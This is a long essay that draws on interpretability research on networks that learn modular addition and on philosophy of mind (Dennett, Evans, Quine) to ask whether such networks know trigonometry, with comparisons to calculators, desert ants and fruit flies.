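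This description has the advantage of covering tasks without angles. In mathematics, a group is a collection of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the turns of a clock hand or the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. Representation theory studies how to replace a group's operations with matrices so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the operations. Chughtai and colleagues trained a network to combine rearrangements of five objects and identified two such sets of matrices in it. One set consists of single numbers, 1 or −1, and the other of four-by-four matrices. Scores computed from these two sets explained 84.8 per cent of the variation in the logits, and discarding everything else reduced the loss by 70 per cent. The embedding could have used 120 dimensions but used only 17, one for the single number and 16 for the entries of the four-by-four matrix.

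If networks trained on clock hands and networks trained on rearrangements do the same kind of thing, their common method is matrix multiplication, and trigonometry is the form it takes when the operations are turns. But they may not do the same kind of thing. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* reports that Stander and colleagues later analyzed networks trained on rearrangements under identical conditions and found that the networks relied on cosets, equal-sized blocks into which a group divides.

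Yip and colleagues describe the neurons as jointly estimating the area under a curve with rectangles. Their description explains only how ReLU neurons double the midpoint's angle, so it adds detail to the Pizza algorithm and doesn't compete with it. It also let them put upper bounds on the error by inspecting the weights alone, where otherwise one can only check the neurons by running them on every pair of inputs. The bounds were loose, between 48 and 70 per cent of the correct value, which is many times the actual error. They take the gap to mean that they don't yet fully understand how the network places its rectangles under the curve.

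*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* replaces the angles with remainders. The Chinese Remainder Theorem implies, for example, that you can identify a whole number below 91 from its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. Each remainder leaves a set of possible numbers. If the remainders are 3 and 10, only the number 10 belongs to both sets.

A prime modulus such as 113 can't be split up like this, but something similar works. At frequency 14, numbers eight apart are next to each other on the circle, so a neuron that responds strongly to 13 also responds to 5 and 21. At frequency 35, the neighbours of 13 are 55 and 84, so the two neighbourhoods have only 13 in common. Real neurons respond to much larger neighbourhoods, which the paper calls approximate cosets, so the network needs several frequencies to single out one number.

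The paper proves that it is enough for the number of frequencies to grow in proportion to the logarithm of the modulus. For p = 113, its formula gives at least a 50% chance that, with four random frequencies, the right answer scores 4 and every other answer scores less than 3.6. Four is close to the five key frequencies in Nanda and colleagues' main network. On this view, the Clock and the Pizza are two ways of carrying out one general strategy. This description covers more networks than either of them, but is less specific about what any particular network does.

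### Waves that are not sines

The description in terms of neighbourhoods has some support from networks whose input weights are not sine waves. Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, trained networks with 256 ReLU neurons and no attention on addition modulo 97. In most neurons, the input weights formed a square wave, jumping between a high and a low value with hardly anything in between. Such a neuron responds to which half of the circle a number is in, but not to where it is within that half.

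The weights still had a frequency and a phase, and the phase of each neuron's output weights was almost exactly the sum of its two input phases. Swaroop measured these frequencies and phases and replaced the original weights with perfect waves. The trained networks were right 99.98 per cent of the time. The rebuilt networks scored 99.96 per cent with cosines throughout, 99.92 per cent with square waves for the inputs and cosines for the outputs, and still 98.4 per cent with square waves throughout. A 512-neuron network built from scratch with only square waves scored 99.9 per cent.

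Square waves don't satisfy the angle-addition identities, but neurons that use them to track rough positions on a circle can still add almost perfectly if there are enough neurons and their phases add up correctly. One can reply that every square wave is a sum of cosines and that the largest cosine performs the addition. Swaroop's proof that the method succeeds with enough neurons relies on averages over square waves. But this reply faces the earlier difficulty that any periodic function can be written as a sum of cosines.

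It isn't clear how common square waves are. He et al. also used ReLU and found weights that fitted cosines almost perfectly. Edelman et al. found periodic weights that were not quite smooth, and suspected ReLU was the cause. When they switched to neurons that square their input, the weights became pure sine waves.

Swaroop also applied the method to networks trained with 30 per cent of their labels wrong. These networks got only 0.4 per cent of unseen sums right, but 95.8 per cent when rebuilt from their own frequencies and phases. They contained the components of the Fourier method even though, as trained, they could not add.

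### A computation that looks disordered in one basis

To write something as a sum of waves, we first have to put the numbers in order, usually the counting order 1, 2, 3 and so on. The network isn't given an order, and one other than the counting order may suit its task better.

*The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) shows how much difference this can make. Nguyen trained a transformer of the same design as Nanda and colleagues' on multiplication modulo 113, leaving out zero. Earlier studies had concluded that networks that learn modular multiplication use all the frequencies, unlike networks that learn addition. Nguyen found the same thing when he kept the numbers in counting order, with no frequency standing out and none of the 512 neurons tuned to a single one.

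He then arranged the numbers as powers of 3. Modulo 113, the first few powers are 3, 9, 27, 81 and 17, and the list runs through every number from 1 to 112 before repeating. The position of a number in this list is its discrete logarithm. To multiply 9 by 27, we can add their positions, 2 and 3, and look up the fifth number, which is 17. The ordinary product is 243, which leaves a remainder of 17 when divided by 113. Multiplying numbers modulo 113 is therefore the same as adding their positions modulo 112.

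| | Counting order | Powers of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Key frequencies in the embedding | 0 | 4 |
| Neurons tuned to one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |
| Gini coefficient of the frequencies | 0.071 | 0.579 |

The Gini coefficient is 0 when all the frequencies are equally strong and approaches 1 when a single one dominates. The two columns describe the same weights using different sets of waves, called bases.

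Nguyen took his ordering of the 112 symbols from the structure of the task, which eases the worry that, with so many possible orderings, one of them would reveal waves in anything. Choosing a different number whose powers cover the whole list would only rename the frequencies. No reordering would make a one-hot code look sparse in frequency, because it would still be a one-hot code. The evidence is limited, though. It compares patterns in the weights and neurons but doesn't include ablations, and about 20 per cent of Nguyen's training runs with this modulus didn't show the pattern.

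The result weakens a common reason for doubting that a network does anything systematic, which is that its insides look like noise. They may look that way because the computation is disordered, or because we have chosen the wrong basis. The result also makes it less clear that "trigonometry" is the right word. The multiplication network places 3, 9 and 27 at equal steps round a circle and combines positions as the trigonometric identities prescribe, but no one would assign those angles to those numbers without already having discrete logarithms in mind.

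### How natural is the algorithm?

People tend to find it bizarre when they first hear that a network adds with sines and cosines, and researchers disagree about whether it is. The argument that the algorithm is natural starts from the one-hot input. Each of the two numbers, a and b, is represented by a list with a 1 in that number's place and 0s elsewhere, and the network has to produce a list with a 1 in the place for the sum. A standard operation called convolution does this. For each place t, it multiplies the entries of the two input lists at every pair of places that add up to t, and adds the products. The only nonzero product comes from place a in the first list and place b in the second, so the total is 1 at a + b and 0 elsewhere.

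If we write two lists as sums of waves, we can convolve them by multiplying their values at each frequency separately. The Fourier transform is essentially the only change of basis that makes this work for every convolution. From this point of view, sines and cosines are what one would expect from a system built mainly out of matrix multiplication.

One objection to this argument is that ordinary addition is also a convolution if the numbers are given as one-hot lists. The argument would therefore predict that a network trained on ordinary sums also learns waves, but such a network seems at least as likely to recover the sizes of the numbers and add them along a line. Networks may learn circles for modular addition because the sums wrap around. However, if the two numbers in every training example for addition modulo 113 sum to 112 or less, the data fit ordinary addition equally well.

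Another objection is that the algorithm seemed obvious only after someone had found it, and that predicting what a network will learn before looking would be more impressive. But teachers explain modular arithmetic with clocks, and the network's sines and cosines are the coordinates of a clock hand, so clock arithmetic would not have been a strange guess.

Training need not find a solution just because it is natural. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* points out that earlier theory often assumed the Fourier basis from the start, and so could not explain why training arrives at it. Edelman and colleagues partly explain this. Training with a slight penalty on large weights tends towards solutions that give the right answer the largest possible lead over the others for a given total weight. They prove that, for addition modulo p in a wide enough network of squaring neurons, every solution with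 the largest possible lead consists of pure waves and uses every frequency. The design did not force this result, because such a network could also have memorised the addition table. The proof covers only squaring neurons and a particular way of measuring total weight, and it doesn't match transformers that use only five frequencies.

### Which theorem would the network know?

Several pieces of mathematics could plausibly describe these networks, including the angle-addition identities, the sum-to-product identities, the multiplication of rotation matrices, an integral, and an approximate version of a theorem about remainders. Anyone who claims that a trained network knows a theorem because its computation conforms to one therefore needs to say which theorem.

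Some of the descriptions are equivalent. Multiplying rotation matrices is the angle-addition identities in another notation, and the sum-to-product identities follow from them in two lines. The choice of description still matters, because we don't usually think that knowing a theorem means knowing everything equivalent to it. Many students know the angle-addition identities and have never heard of representation theory. We can tell which one students know because they state one formula and not the other, or use one in a proof, but a network that outputs only a list of scores gives us no such evidence. If we credit the network with whatever the equivalent descriptions have in common, the content would be something like "one turn followed by another is a single turn through the combined angle". That is a fact about rotation, and we call it trigonometry because of how we write it down.

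The other response is that some of the descriptions are not equivalent, because they predict different results when we interfere with the network. The Clock and the Pizza predict different results for nearly opposite numbers when only one circle remains, and Zhong and colleagues' experiment distinguished between them. If the exact shape of the waves were essential, Swaroop's substitutions should have ruined the network's accuracy, but they barely changed it. If the network is approximating an integral, removing neurons whose phases are bunched together should distort the estimated area much more than removing the same number spread evenly round the circle. So the claim that the network follows one of these procedures could turn out to be false.

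Interventions of this kind can't distinguish between the identities and the matrices, though, because the entries of the matrices are the same sines and cosines that appear in the identities. Training networks on other groups might show which description generalises better, but it wouldn't reveal anything more about the network that adds. Experiments on a particular network can show whether it multiplies coordinates or averages points, but not whether it knows trigonometry or representation theory.

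## Is this competence without comprehension?

Someone could accept everything researchers have found inside these networks and still deny that a network knows anything. On this view, the network has what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls "competence without comprehension", meaning that it does a task well, for good reasons, without grasping them.

Dennett, in *'A Perfect and Beautiful Machine'* (2012), traces the idea of competence without comprehension to Charles Darwin and Alan Turing. Before Turing, computers were people. Thousands of clerks calculated tables for navigation and gunnery, and they had to understand some mathematics to do it. Turing broke their work into steps so small that none required understanding. For example, if a clerk has trouble telling 99999999999 from 9999999999, a machine can replace that comparison with many easier ones. Dennett concludes that to be a perfect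 computing machine, "it is not requisite to know what arithmetic is".

Dennett's wording imitates Robert MacKenzie, a critic of Darwin who thought it absurd that anything could make a perfect and beautiful machine without knowing how. Dennett thinks MacKenzie described Darwin's theory correctly and was wrong only to find it absurd. Natural selection produces designs that work for good reasons, although nobody had those reasons in mind.

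In his 2017 book, *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*, Dennett calls these reasons free-floating rationales. An animal may lure a predator away without understanding why. According to The Economist's *How humans became intelligent*, the rationale is implicit in the animal's design. The New York Review of Books points out that the claim covers people too, since we digest meals and turn sound waves into sentences for reasons that are not our own. Dennett contrasts a termite mound with the Barcelona church it resembles, Antoni Gaudí's Sagrada Familia. No termite planned the mound the way Gaudí planned the church.

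### Training in the role of selection

The network that adds modulo 113 seems to resemble a termite mound in this sense, with training in place of natural selection. Training lowers the loss and keeps the weights small, and neither criterion is defined in terms of cosines.

There are good reasons for much of what researchers found inside the network. For example, the two products in the cosine identity carry almost equal weight because any mismatch would add an unwanted wave in a − b. Such reasons explain why the weights give right answers, and so why training arrived at them and kept them. But researchers, not the network, used the angle-addition identities to explain why the circuit works, and they did so on paper after training had finished. In *Darwin’s “strange inversion of reasoning”*, Dennett describes people as having come to discern the reasons for life's adaptations, and researchers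 who take a network apart are in much the same position.

The analogy with natural selection isn't perfect. Selection works on a population whose members vary at random, while training calculates which way to change a single network. The network's purpose also isn't free-floating, because people chose the examples and the loss to get something that adds. Addition was their only goal, so if we read the network's design for what it is meant to do, we find addition and not trigonometry.

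How much follows from the fact that the network doesn't represent the reasons for its success? It follows that the network doesn't understand why its method works, and that it lacks explicit knowledge of the identities. It doesn't follow that it lacks every kind of knowledge of the method. A cyclist who leans into a bend is relying on facts about forces that she may never have heard of, and she still knows how to ride. (Beckmann and Queloz set the bar for understanding elsewhere, at a grasp of the rule that unifies the sums.)

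### Is it idle to say that the network knows?

A more ambitious argument tries to rule out the remaining kinds of knowledge as well:

1. The network's weights and its input together determine every output.
2. So knowledge of trigonometry cannot be a further cause of the outputs, on top of the weights.
3. An attribution that adds no cause explains nothing.
4. So crediting the network with the knowledge is idle, and we should stop doing it.

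The first step is clearly true. Someone could calculate all 113 logits for 55 + 71 by hand from the weights without mentioning an angle. But then the Fourier multiplication algorithm isn't a further cause either, because the individual multiplications and additions determine the answer whether or not anyone describes them as rotating a point round a circle. By the same reasoning, a mathematician's knowledge would have no effect on what she writes, since her neurons determine every word. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim raised this kind of problem for mental causes in general, and there is still no agreed solution. Since the argument counts against the mathematician's knowledge as much as the network's, we can't use it to identify what the network in particular lacks.

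The argument fails at its third step, because a description can explain something without adding a cause if it captures what differently wired systems have in common. Nanda and colleagues trained the same design from five random starting points, and the resulting networks used different frequencies. We learn very little about one network from a list of another's weights. The description "it runs the Fourier multiplication algorithm" applies to all five, and we can test its consequences. For example, if we keep only the waves in a + b, the network should still answer correctly.

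This reply works for the algorithm. It's less clear that it works for knowledge, because saying that the network knows the identities would have to explain something that saying it runs the algorithm doesn't. For example, it might identify something that the Clock network, the Pizza network and a student at a blackboard have in common and that we couldn't learn from their separate procedures. An obvious candidate is that anyone who knows the identities can use them for more than one job. If the networks can't, it is hard to see what attributing knowledge to them would explain. A weaker version of the argument therefore succeeds: nothing we have seen the one-layer network do needs to be explained by knowledge of trigonometry. The network's behaviour could overturn this version, though not the original.

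### Comprehension by degrees

Dennett's view is less dismissive than his slogan. He writes that a computer's central processor doesn't really understand addition but "sorta" does, in the minimal sense that it reliably adds when called upon and puts the sum in the right place. Similarly, a chess program sorta understands that its queen is in danger. He doesn't think real comprehension begins at any particular point on the scale, even for people. A small child sorta understands her own sentence "Daddy is a doctor", and Dennett says he sorta understands E = mc².

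To apply this to the network, we still have to say what it sorta understands. Dennett credits the processor with addition, the job the rest of the computer relies on it to do, but not with the rules of binary logic that its circuits embody. He distinguishes between how a component's parts are put together and what the component does for the level above. The whole network adds modulo 113, and the sines and cosines are part of how it is put together.

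This changes one level down. The neurons tuned to frequency 14 have a trigonometric job, which is to turn waves that depend on a and b into waves that depend on a + b, for the output weights to use. On Dennett's scheme, the network sorta understands modular addition, while a group of its neurons sorta understands how to combine two turns into one. This isn't quite what people mean when they say that the network knows trigonometry, but it attributes the trigonometry to the part of the network where the experiments found it.

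Dennett also held that we may attribute beliefs to a thing if doing so predicts its behaviour well. He called this taking the intentional stance. As *Habits* summarises it, we treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its place in the world and its purpose, and predict that it will act accordingly. His examples include dogs and chess computers.

The intentional stance works very well here. If we suppose that the network wants to give the right remainder and has true beliefs about remainders, we can predict its answer to nearly all of the 12,769 sums without looking inside. But the beliefs we need are ones like "55 + 71 = 13 (mod 113)". Adding a belief in the angle-addition identities doesn't improve the predictions, and the stance would work just as well on a program that looked up its answers in a table.

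Cosines do help us predict how the network goes wrong. If we removed every frequency except 14, we would expect the network to confuse candidates eight places apart, because their scores would be almost equal. But to predict this, we have to think of the network as a mechanism with a part missing, instead of asking what a rational agent would believe.

### A calculator's sine key

If carrying out the identities were enough for knowing them, pocket calculators would be ahead of the network. Many of them work out sines by a method called CORDIC, which the engineer Jack Volder published in 1959. The calculator stores a short list of angles whose tangents are 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, which are about 45, 26.6, 14.0 and 7.1 degrees. It starts with a point at angle zero and turns it by each stored angle in order, forwards if the point hasn't yet reached the target and backwards if it has gone past.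 Each turn uses the angle-addition identities with a common factor taken out:

cos(x + y) = cos y × (cos x − sin x tan y)

sin(x + y) = cos y × (sin x + cos x tan y)

Because tan y is always a half, a quarter or another power of one half, multiplying by it in binary only means shifting the digits. Calculators that work in decimal use tenths and hundredths instead. The factors of cos y are the same whichever way the turns go, so the calculator can account for all of them at the start by placing the point 0.607 from the centre instead of 1.

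For an angle of 30 degrees, the first six turns take the point to 45, 18.4, 32.5, 25.3, 28.9 and 30.7 degrees. Its coordinates are then 0.860 and 0.511, while the cosine and sine of 30 degrees are 0.866 and 0.5. Further turns give more correct digits.

The calculator carries out both identities at every step, which makes it a much clearer case than the network, whose neurons together only approximate a multiplication. The calculator also has a task that calls for trigonometry whenever someone presses its "sin" key. The network never has such a task, just as the dancer who unwittingly spells out a poem in semaphore is never in a situation that calls for semaphore.

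Most people would say that a calculator knows no trigonometry. Dennett might say that it "sorta" does, but that would put the calculator at least level with the network. Anyone who wants to say that only the network knows trigonometry has to find a difference between the two. An obvious one is that engineers put the calculator's method into it, whereas the network learned its own.

### A network with its weights written in

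*Grokking modular arithmetic* (Gromov, 2023) sets every weight in a network of squaring neurons by formula instead of by training. Each neuron's input weights follow one cosine for a and another for b, with separate random phases, and its output phase is the sum of those two phases. As before, the wave in a + b adds up across neurons while the unwanted waves largely cancel. With enough neurons, the network gets every sum right.

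Gromov then trained networks of the same design in the usual way and found that they learned almost the same weights. In the trained networks, the output phase was close to the sum of the input phases, and the unwanted waves cancelled better than they do with random phases. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) reports a similar resemblance in a network that learned to add four numbers modulo 11.

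Gromov knew the trigonometry, and his derivation reaches one of its main formulas "after some trigonometry". The network he designed in advance works in nearly the same way as the trained one, which nobody designed. If what a system knows depends only on how it works now, then either both networks know the identities or neither does, and learning can't be what sets the trained network apart from the calculator.

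One could reply that whether a network knows trigonometry depends partly on its history. On this view, the network with written-in weights merely stores some of Gromov's knowledge, as a letter might, while the trained network arrived at its method from examples. This is not unreasonable, since we often give people credit for working something out that we wouldn't give them for copying it down. But if two networks can have the same circuit and only one of them knows trigonometry, we can't tell which one by examining the circuit. The Fourier analysis and the ablations would then be at best half of the case for knowledge, and the rest would depend on where the weights came from.

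### Learning without neurons

Learning from examples is not special to neural networks, either. Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues produced grokking in a kernel machine, which has no neurons (*Emergence in non-neural models*, 2024). A kernel machine keeps its training examples and answers a new question by measuring how similar the question is to each example, then combining the examples' answers.

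An ordinary kernel machine uses a fixed measure of similarity, but Mallinar and colleagues let the measure change. They fitted the machine to the training examples, calculated which features of the input its answers were most sensitive to, and stretched the inputs so that those features counted for more. They then repeated these steps. On addition modulo 61, the machine got every training example right in every round. Its accuracy on unseen sums was no better than chance for about eight rounds, then rose rapidly to 100 per cent.

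The record of what the machine was sensitive to is a grid of numbers, and stripes appeared in it over successive rounds. In the part of the grid that links the first number with the second, the entry for each pair came to depend only on how far apart the two are round the clock (or, in a variant, only on their sum). A grid whose entries depend only on this distance is called circulant. If we put a wave through a circulant grid, we get the same wave back, rescaled and shifted, which connects the stripes with Fourier analysis. Mallinar and colleagues found the same kind of stripes in neural networks they trained on the task.

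Mallinar and colleagues also proved that a kernel machine with suitable grids is equivalent to the Fourier multiplication algorithm. In the proof, the machine trains on every possible example and has a separate grid for each answer, unlike the machine in the experiments. For subtraction, the grid for the answer 5 has a 1 for each pair of numbers five apart and a 0 everywhere else, so it already encodes which pairs give that answer before training starts. The Fourier algorithm in the proof uses every frequency, so it gives 1 to the right answer and 0 to the others, as any ideal adder would. The proof shows that the two methods produce the same results, even for inputs that blend several numbers together, but not that they take the same steps. For the machine that learned its own grid, the researchers only conjecture a connection with Fourier transforms.

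The stripes are a good example of a pattern that very different systems share, and we would miss it if we looked only at one system's weights or another's stored examples. But is the pattern trigonometry? Mallinar and colleagues gave an ordinary kernel machine inputs transformed with a random circulant grid. It learned modular addition easily, and did better than the machines that had to find their own stripes. Such a grid favours no particular set of frequencies, but it treats all positions on the clock alike, and this seems to be what matters. If the neural network and the kernel machine both know something, it might be better to say that they know the clock has no special starting point.

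The kernel machine uses its stored examples every time it answers, and it still gets every unseen sum right. This is also a problem for the view that a system must either memorise or compute.

### Ants that get the angles slightly wrong

With animals, researchers have often had to work the other way round, from performance to mechanism. The desert ant *Cataglyphis* follows a winding path in search of food and then walks straight home. It does this by path integration, keeping a running record of the nest's distance and direction. Doing this exactly requires trigonometry. If an ant walks 10 metres north and then 5 metres east, the nest is 11.2 metres away, 26.6 degrees west of south.

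In *Path integration in desert ants, Cataglyphis fortis*, Müller and Wehner (1988) trained ants to walk to food through channels with a bend in them, then released them in the open. The ants didn't head exactly towards home, and the size of the error depended on how sharp the bend was and how long the two legs of the route were. A simple formula with no trigonometry in it fitted the errors well. Müller and Wehner concluded that the ants use an approximation and don't perform a true vector summation "as a human navigator does".

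The ants' errors were useful because they gave evidence of their method. An ant that walked straight to its nest could have been using any method that works, just as a network that gets every sum right might be using the Clock, the Pizza or a table. Seeing ants find their way home would not have been enough to conclude that they must be doing trigonometry.

The ants' errors also don't show that their brains are incapable of trigonometry. Wehner, Michel and Antonsen (1996), in *Visual navigation in insects*, warn against assuming that an algorithm that describes what a brain achieves is also how the brain works. They mention a model of a neural circuit that produces the ants' approximate answer with one choice of settings and the exact answer with slightly different ones.

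Wehner and colleagues think the errors are useful to the ants. An ant that errs heads towards the first leg of its outward journey, where it may come across familiar ground. This is another free-floating rationale, but for getting the trigonometry wrong. It also makes conformity to the formulas look like a strange test of knowledge, since a small adjustment to the circuit would make a failing ant pass but might leave it worse at getting home.

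Ants seem to know where things are. In *Vector-based navigation in desert ants*, Voegeli, Sommer and colleagues (2024) trained ants to visit two feeders in separate channels, 45 degrees apart as seen from the nest. They then removed the first feeder and opened a new channel that led towards the site of the second. None of the ants had ever walked directly from one feeder to the other, but 40 of the 60 first turned back on the side where the second feeder should have been. Ants that knew only the first feeder split almost evenly, with eight on one side and nine on the other.

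The channel walls hide part of the sky, which distorts the ants' sense of direction by a known amount. The ants concentrated their search closer to where this distorted sense would have placed the second feeder than to where it really was. If the ants remembered the positions of both feeders, that explains both the new route and the mistake. We don't also need to say that they know the rule for getting from two positions to the route between them.

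### Flies that add angles

The evidence on fruit flies comes from their brains. *Building an allocentric travelling direction signal via vector computation* (Lyu, Abbott and Maimon, 2022) examines how a fly keeps track of its direction of travel when the wind blows it sideways. If the fly is facing 40 degrees to the right of the sun and drifting 90 degrees to the right of the way it faces, it is travelling 130 degrees to the right of the sun. The fly has to add the two angles, as the network does on its clock face.

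Part of the fly's brain contains rows of neurons in which each position stands for a direction. The activity along a row forms a wave. The position of the wave's peak gives the angle of a vector (an arrow with a length and a direction), and the height of the wave gives the length. If A is the length and α the angle, the wave is A cos(θ − α), where θ is the position along the row. By the angle-addition identities, this equals

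A cos α cos θ + A sin α sin θ.

The numbers A cos α and A sin α are the coordinates of the arrow's tip, so adding two waves adds the coordinates and gives the wave for the combined arrow. *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs* (Hulse et al., 2021) suggests that this may be why one group of neurons turns the fly's heading signal into a sine-shaped wave, though the fly can't give that reason itself.

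Four populations of neurons carry copies of the heading wave. The wiring shifts these copies by 45 or 135 degrees to either side, and signals about the fly's motion set their heights. A wave is high if the fly is moving in the corresponding direction. In other words, the circuit multiplies a wave that depends on the heading H by a cosine that depends on the drift T. If we idealise the circuit a little and add up the four waves, with s standing for the four shifts, we get

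the sum of cos(T − s) × cos(θ − H − s) = 2 cos(θ − H − T).

This is largest where θ equals the direction of travel, H + T. It has the same form as the Clock's score for a candidate answer c, cos(w_k(a + b − c)), with the position along the row in place of the candidate. Lyu and colleagues compare the multiplication with attention in language models.

When the researchers put the measured wave heights into their model, it accurately predicted the position of the final peak without any adjustable numbers. Silencing the neurons behind the two backward-pointing waves brought the travel signal closer to the heading, and exciting them turned it by about 180 degrees. Both results are what adding arrows would predict. The evidence is weaker because, in these experiments, the researchers read the signal from a neighbouring set of cells and had to exclude about 70 per cent of the flies for flying poorly.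 Still, interventions on a living brain that match the mathematical predictions are about the strongest evidence of mechanism available.

In Rockefeller University's *How a fly's brain calculates its position in space*, Maimon calls the circuit "an explicit implementation of vector math in a brain" and says that insects have "explicit knowledge of their traveling direction". By "explicit" he seems to mean that the activity of some neurons signals the direction, which is much less than being able to state it. He says that the insects know their direction, but not that they know vector mathematics. If we described the network in the same way, we would say that it implements the angle-addition identities and knows, at most, what 55 and 71 add up to.

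Maimon's choice of words doesn't settle the matter, because he wasn't asking what flies know about mathematics. But the fly multiplies a wave in one angle by a cosine of the other and adds the results, and interventions confirm that its sense of direction depends on this. If the network knows the trigonometric identities because of how it adds, it is hard to see why the fly doesn't know them too.

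## Does the network have tacit knowledge of the identities?

The fly's brain has a signal for the direction of travel, but nobody has found a signal for the rule that produces that direction. The same distinction applies to the network. When it receives 55 and 71, the activity of its neurons along one direction is close to a fixed multiple of cos(w_14(55 + 71)). That cosine is a value that changes with the inputs, while the angle-addition identity is a law about how such values are related for all inputs. A network could represent every value it needs without representing the identity.

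### Representing a value and representing a law

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) gives three criteria, taken from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, for saying that a pattern of activity represents a feature. The pattern must carry information about the feature and must influence the system's behaviour in a way that bears on the task, and the system must be able to misrepresent the feature.

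A system can carry information about something without representing it. In Millière and Buckner's example, someone throws block letters into a pond, and a person with good enough instruments works out from the ripples which word they spelled. The pond doesn't represent the word, because nothing in the pond uses the information in the ripples.

The values in the network are better candidates for representations than the ripples are. The activity along each of the ten output directions carries information about w_k(a + b), since a cosine or sine of that angle accounts for most of its variation. The network also uses this activity, since it does worse than chance when the activity is removed. To test whether the activity can misrepresent, we could record it while the network computes 3 + 5 and insert it while the network computes 55 + 71. (Millière and Buckner describe this technique, called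 activation patching, in language models.) If the account of the algorithm is right, the network should answer 8 instead of 13. It would then be natural to say that its internal state misrepresented the sum. We can call the state wrong, and not just different, because the network was trained to answer 13 to 55 + 71.

The identity always holds, so no pattern of activity can depend on whether it holds. The weights do carry information about which operation the training examples followed, because training on subtraction instead of addition would have produced different weights. But trigonometry would have been the same in either case, so this information is about the examples, not about cosines.

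Misrepresentation is also a problem. Suppose we reverse the sign of the second term in both identities:

cos x cos y + sin x sin y = cos(x − y)

sin x cos y − cos x sin y = sin(x − y)

A network whose weights followed these formulas would subtract, which would be a fault only if we had trained it to add. Even then, its mistakes would be about sums. A student who writes cos(x + y) = cos x cos y + sin x sin y has a false belief about cosines, and it's hard to think of any state of the network that we could describe that way.

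By these criteria, the network represents values but not the law. If a system could know a rule only by representing it, this would show that the network does not know the law.

### Rules that nobody wrote down

Dennett gave a well-known reason to doubt this in his 1970s review of Jerry Fodor's book *The Language of Thought*. The designer of a chess program had said of a rival program that it thinks it should get its queen out early. This description was useful because it helped opponents predict how the program would play. But no line of the program's code was an instruction to bring the queen out early. The tendency resulted from many instructions about other matters.

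The chess program shows that we sometimes have good reason to attribute an attitude to a system even if nobody could find it written down inside. Attributing the attitude helped to predict the program's moves, but as we have seen, attributing a belief in the angle-addition identities doesn't help to predict the network's answers. The case for the network is stronger in one respect, because researchers have traced its combining of angles to particular groups of neurons, whereas the chess program's fondness for early queen moves may have had no single source. If the network knows any trigonometry, it must be because of the mechanism that combines the angles.

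An older argument explains why a rule in use need not be stored as a premise. In a dialogue that Lewis Carroll published in 1895, a tortoise accepts that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing, but refuses to conclude that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles gets him to accept a third premise, that if the first two are true then the conclusion is true. The tortoise still asks why he should accept the conclusion. Achilles then offers a fourth premise, that if the first three are true then so is the conclusion, and the exchange repeats without end.

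The usual moral is that adding premises cannot replace the step of drawing a conclusion from them. If engineers stored the cosine identity in the network as a formula, the network would still need parts that multiplied the two cosines for 55 and 71, multiplied the two sines, and subtracted the second product from the first. Those parts would work equally well without the formula, so the lack of a stored identity is not a defect.

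Carroll's argument doesn't show that conforming to a rule is enough to know it. A marble rolling down a chute conforms to the laws of mechanics without knowing them. We still need a way to distinguish knowing a rule without stating it from merely behaving as the rule describes.

### Fitting a rule and being guided by it

Linguists have long faced this problem. English speakers turn "The man who is tall is happy" into the question "Is the man who is tall happy?" A simpler rule would move the first "is" to the front, but that would produce "Is the man who tall is happy?", which speakers don't say. The correct rule depends on the structure of the sentence, and most speakers could not state it. Noam Chomsky holds that they still know it. He offered "cognize" as an alternative for anyone who objected to "know".

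According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language*, everyone in the debate agrees that such knowledge would differ from ordinary knowledge. People who have it can rarely say what they know, and it is largely inaccessible to consciousness. Philosophers introduced the term "tacit knowledge" to mark the difference.

In 1970 the philosopher W. V. Quine objected that Chomsky was blurring the difference between fitting a rule and being guided by it. Behaviour fits a rule if the rule describes it correctly. According to Quine, a rule guides someone's behaviour only if the person knows the rule and can state it. Two different grammars may allow the same sentences, so a speaker's behaviour can fit both. Quine asked what evidence could show that one of them was guiding a speaker who had never heard of either.

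Modular addition is a very clear case of Quine's question. A lookup table and the Fourier multiplication algorithm give the same answers to all 12,769 sums, so a system's correct answers are consistent with both.

### A language with a hundred sentences

Gareth Evans answered Quine in 1981 by looking at the causes of a speaker's behaviour. His example was a language with ten names (a, b, c and so on) and ten predicates (F, G, H and so on). Each sentence joins one predicate to one name, so there are a hundred sentences. If "a" names John and "F" applies to bald things, then "Fa" means that John is bald.

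We could describe a speaker's understanding of this language with a list of a hundred statements, one for each sentence. Or we could use a compositional theory, which derives the meaning of each sentence from the meanings of its parts. This theory has twenty-one axioms. Ten specify what the names refer to, ten specify what the predicates apply to, and the last states that a sentence is true if and only if its predicate applies to the thing named.

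The list and the theory agree about every sentence, but according to Evans, they can differ as descriptions of a speaker. Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, explains Evans's idea in terms of dispositions. A speaker tacitly knows that "a" names John if she has a certain disposition whenever she hears "a" joined to a predicate whose meaning she tacitly knows. She is disposed to judge that the sentence is true if and only if John has the property that the predicate expresses. For example, if the predicate means "is bald", she will judge that the sentence is true if and only if John is bald. The corresponding disposition for a predicate works with any name.

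Evans meant by this that some underlying state of the speaker causes her responses, not just that she would respond in certain ways. If the list is the right description, there are a hundred such states, and each one explains her understanding of a single sentence. If the compositional theory is right, there are twenty, her understanding of any sentence depends on two of them, and each state helps explain her understanding of ten sentences.

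This difference has observable consequences. Someone who learns "Fa" and "Gb" and then understands "Ga" without having heard it probably has separate states for the words. Someone with a hundred unconnected dispositions would have to learn each sentence separately. If the compositional speaker forgets what "a" means, through illness or otherwise, they lose all ten sentences about John at once, but the other speaker could lose "Fa" and keep "Ga".

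Martin Davies, who developed Evans's account in 1987, also considers how speakers revise their understanding. Suppose a speaker thinks "Fa" is about John, and we tell her it is about Jack. If she then changes her understanding of the other nine sentences containing "a" without further correction, one state probably underlies her understanding of all ten. In general, Davies requires the structure of causes in the speaker to mirror the structure of derivations in the theory. Where the theory uses one axiom to derive several results, one state of the speaker should help explain all the corresponding abilities.

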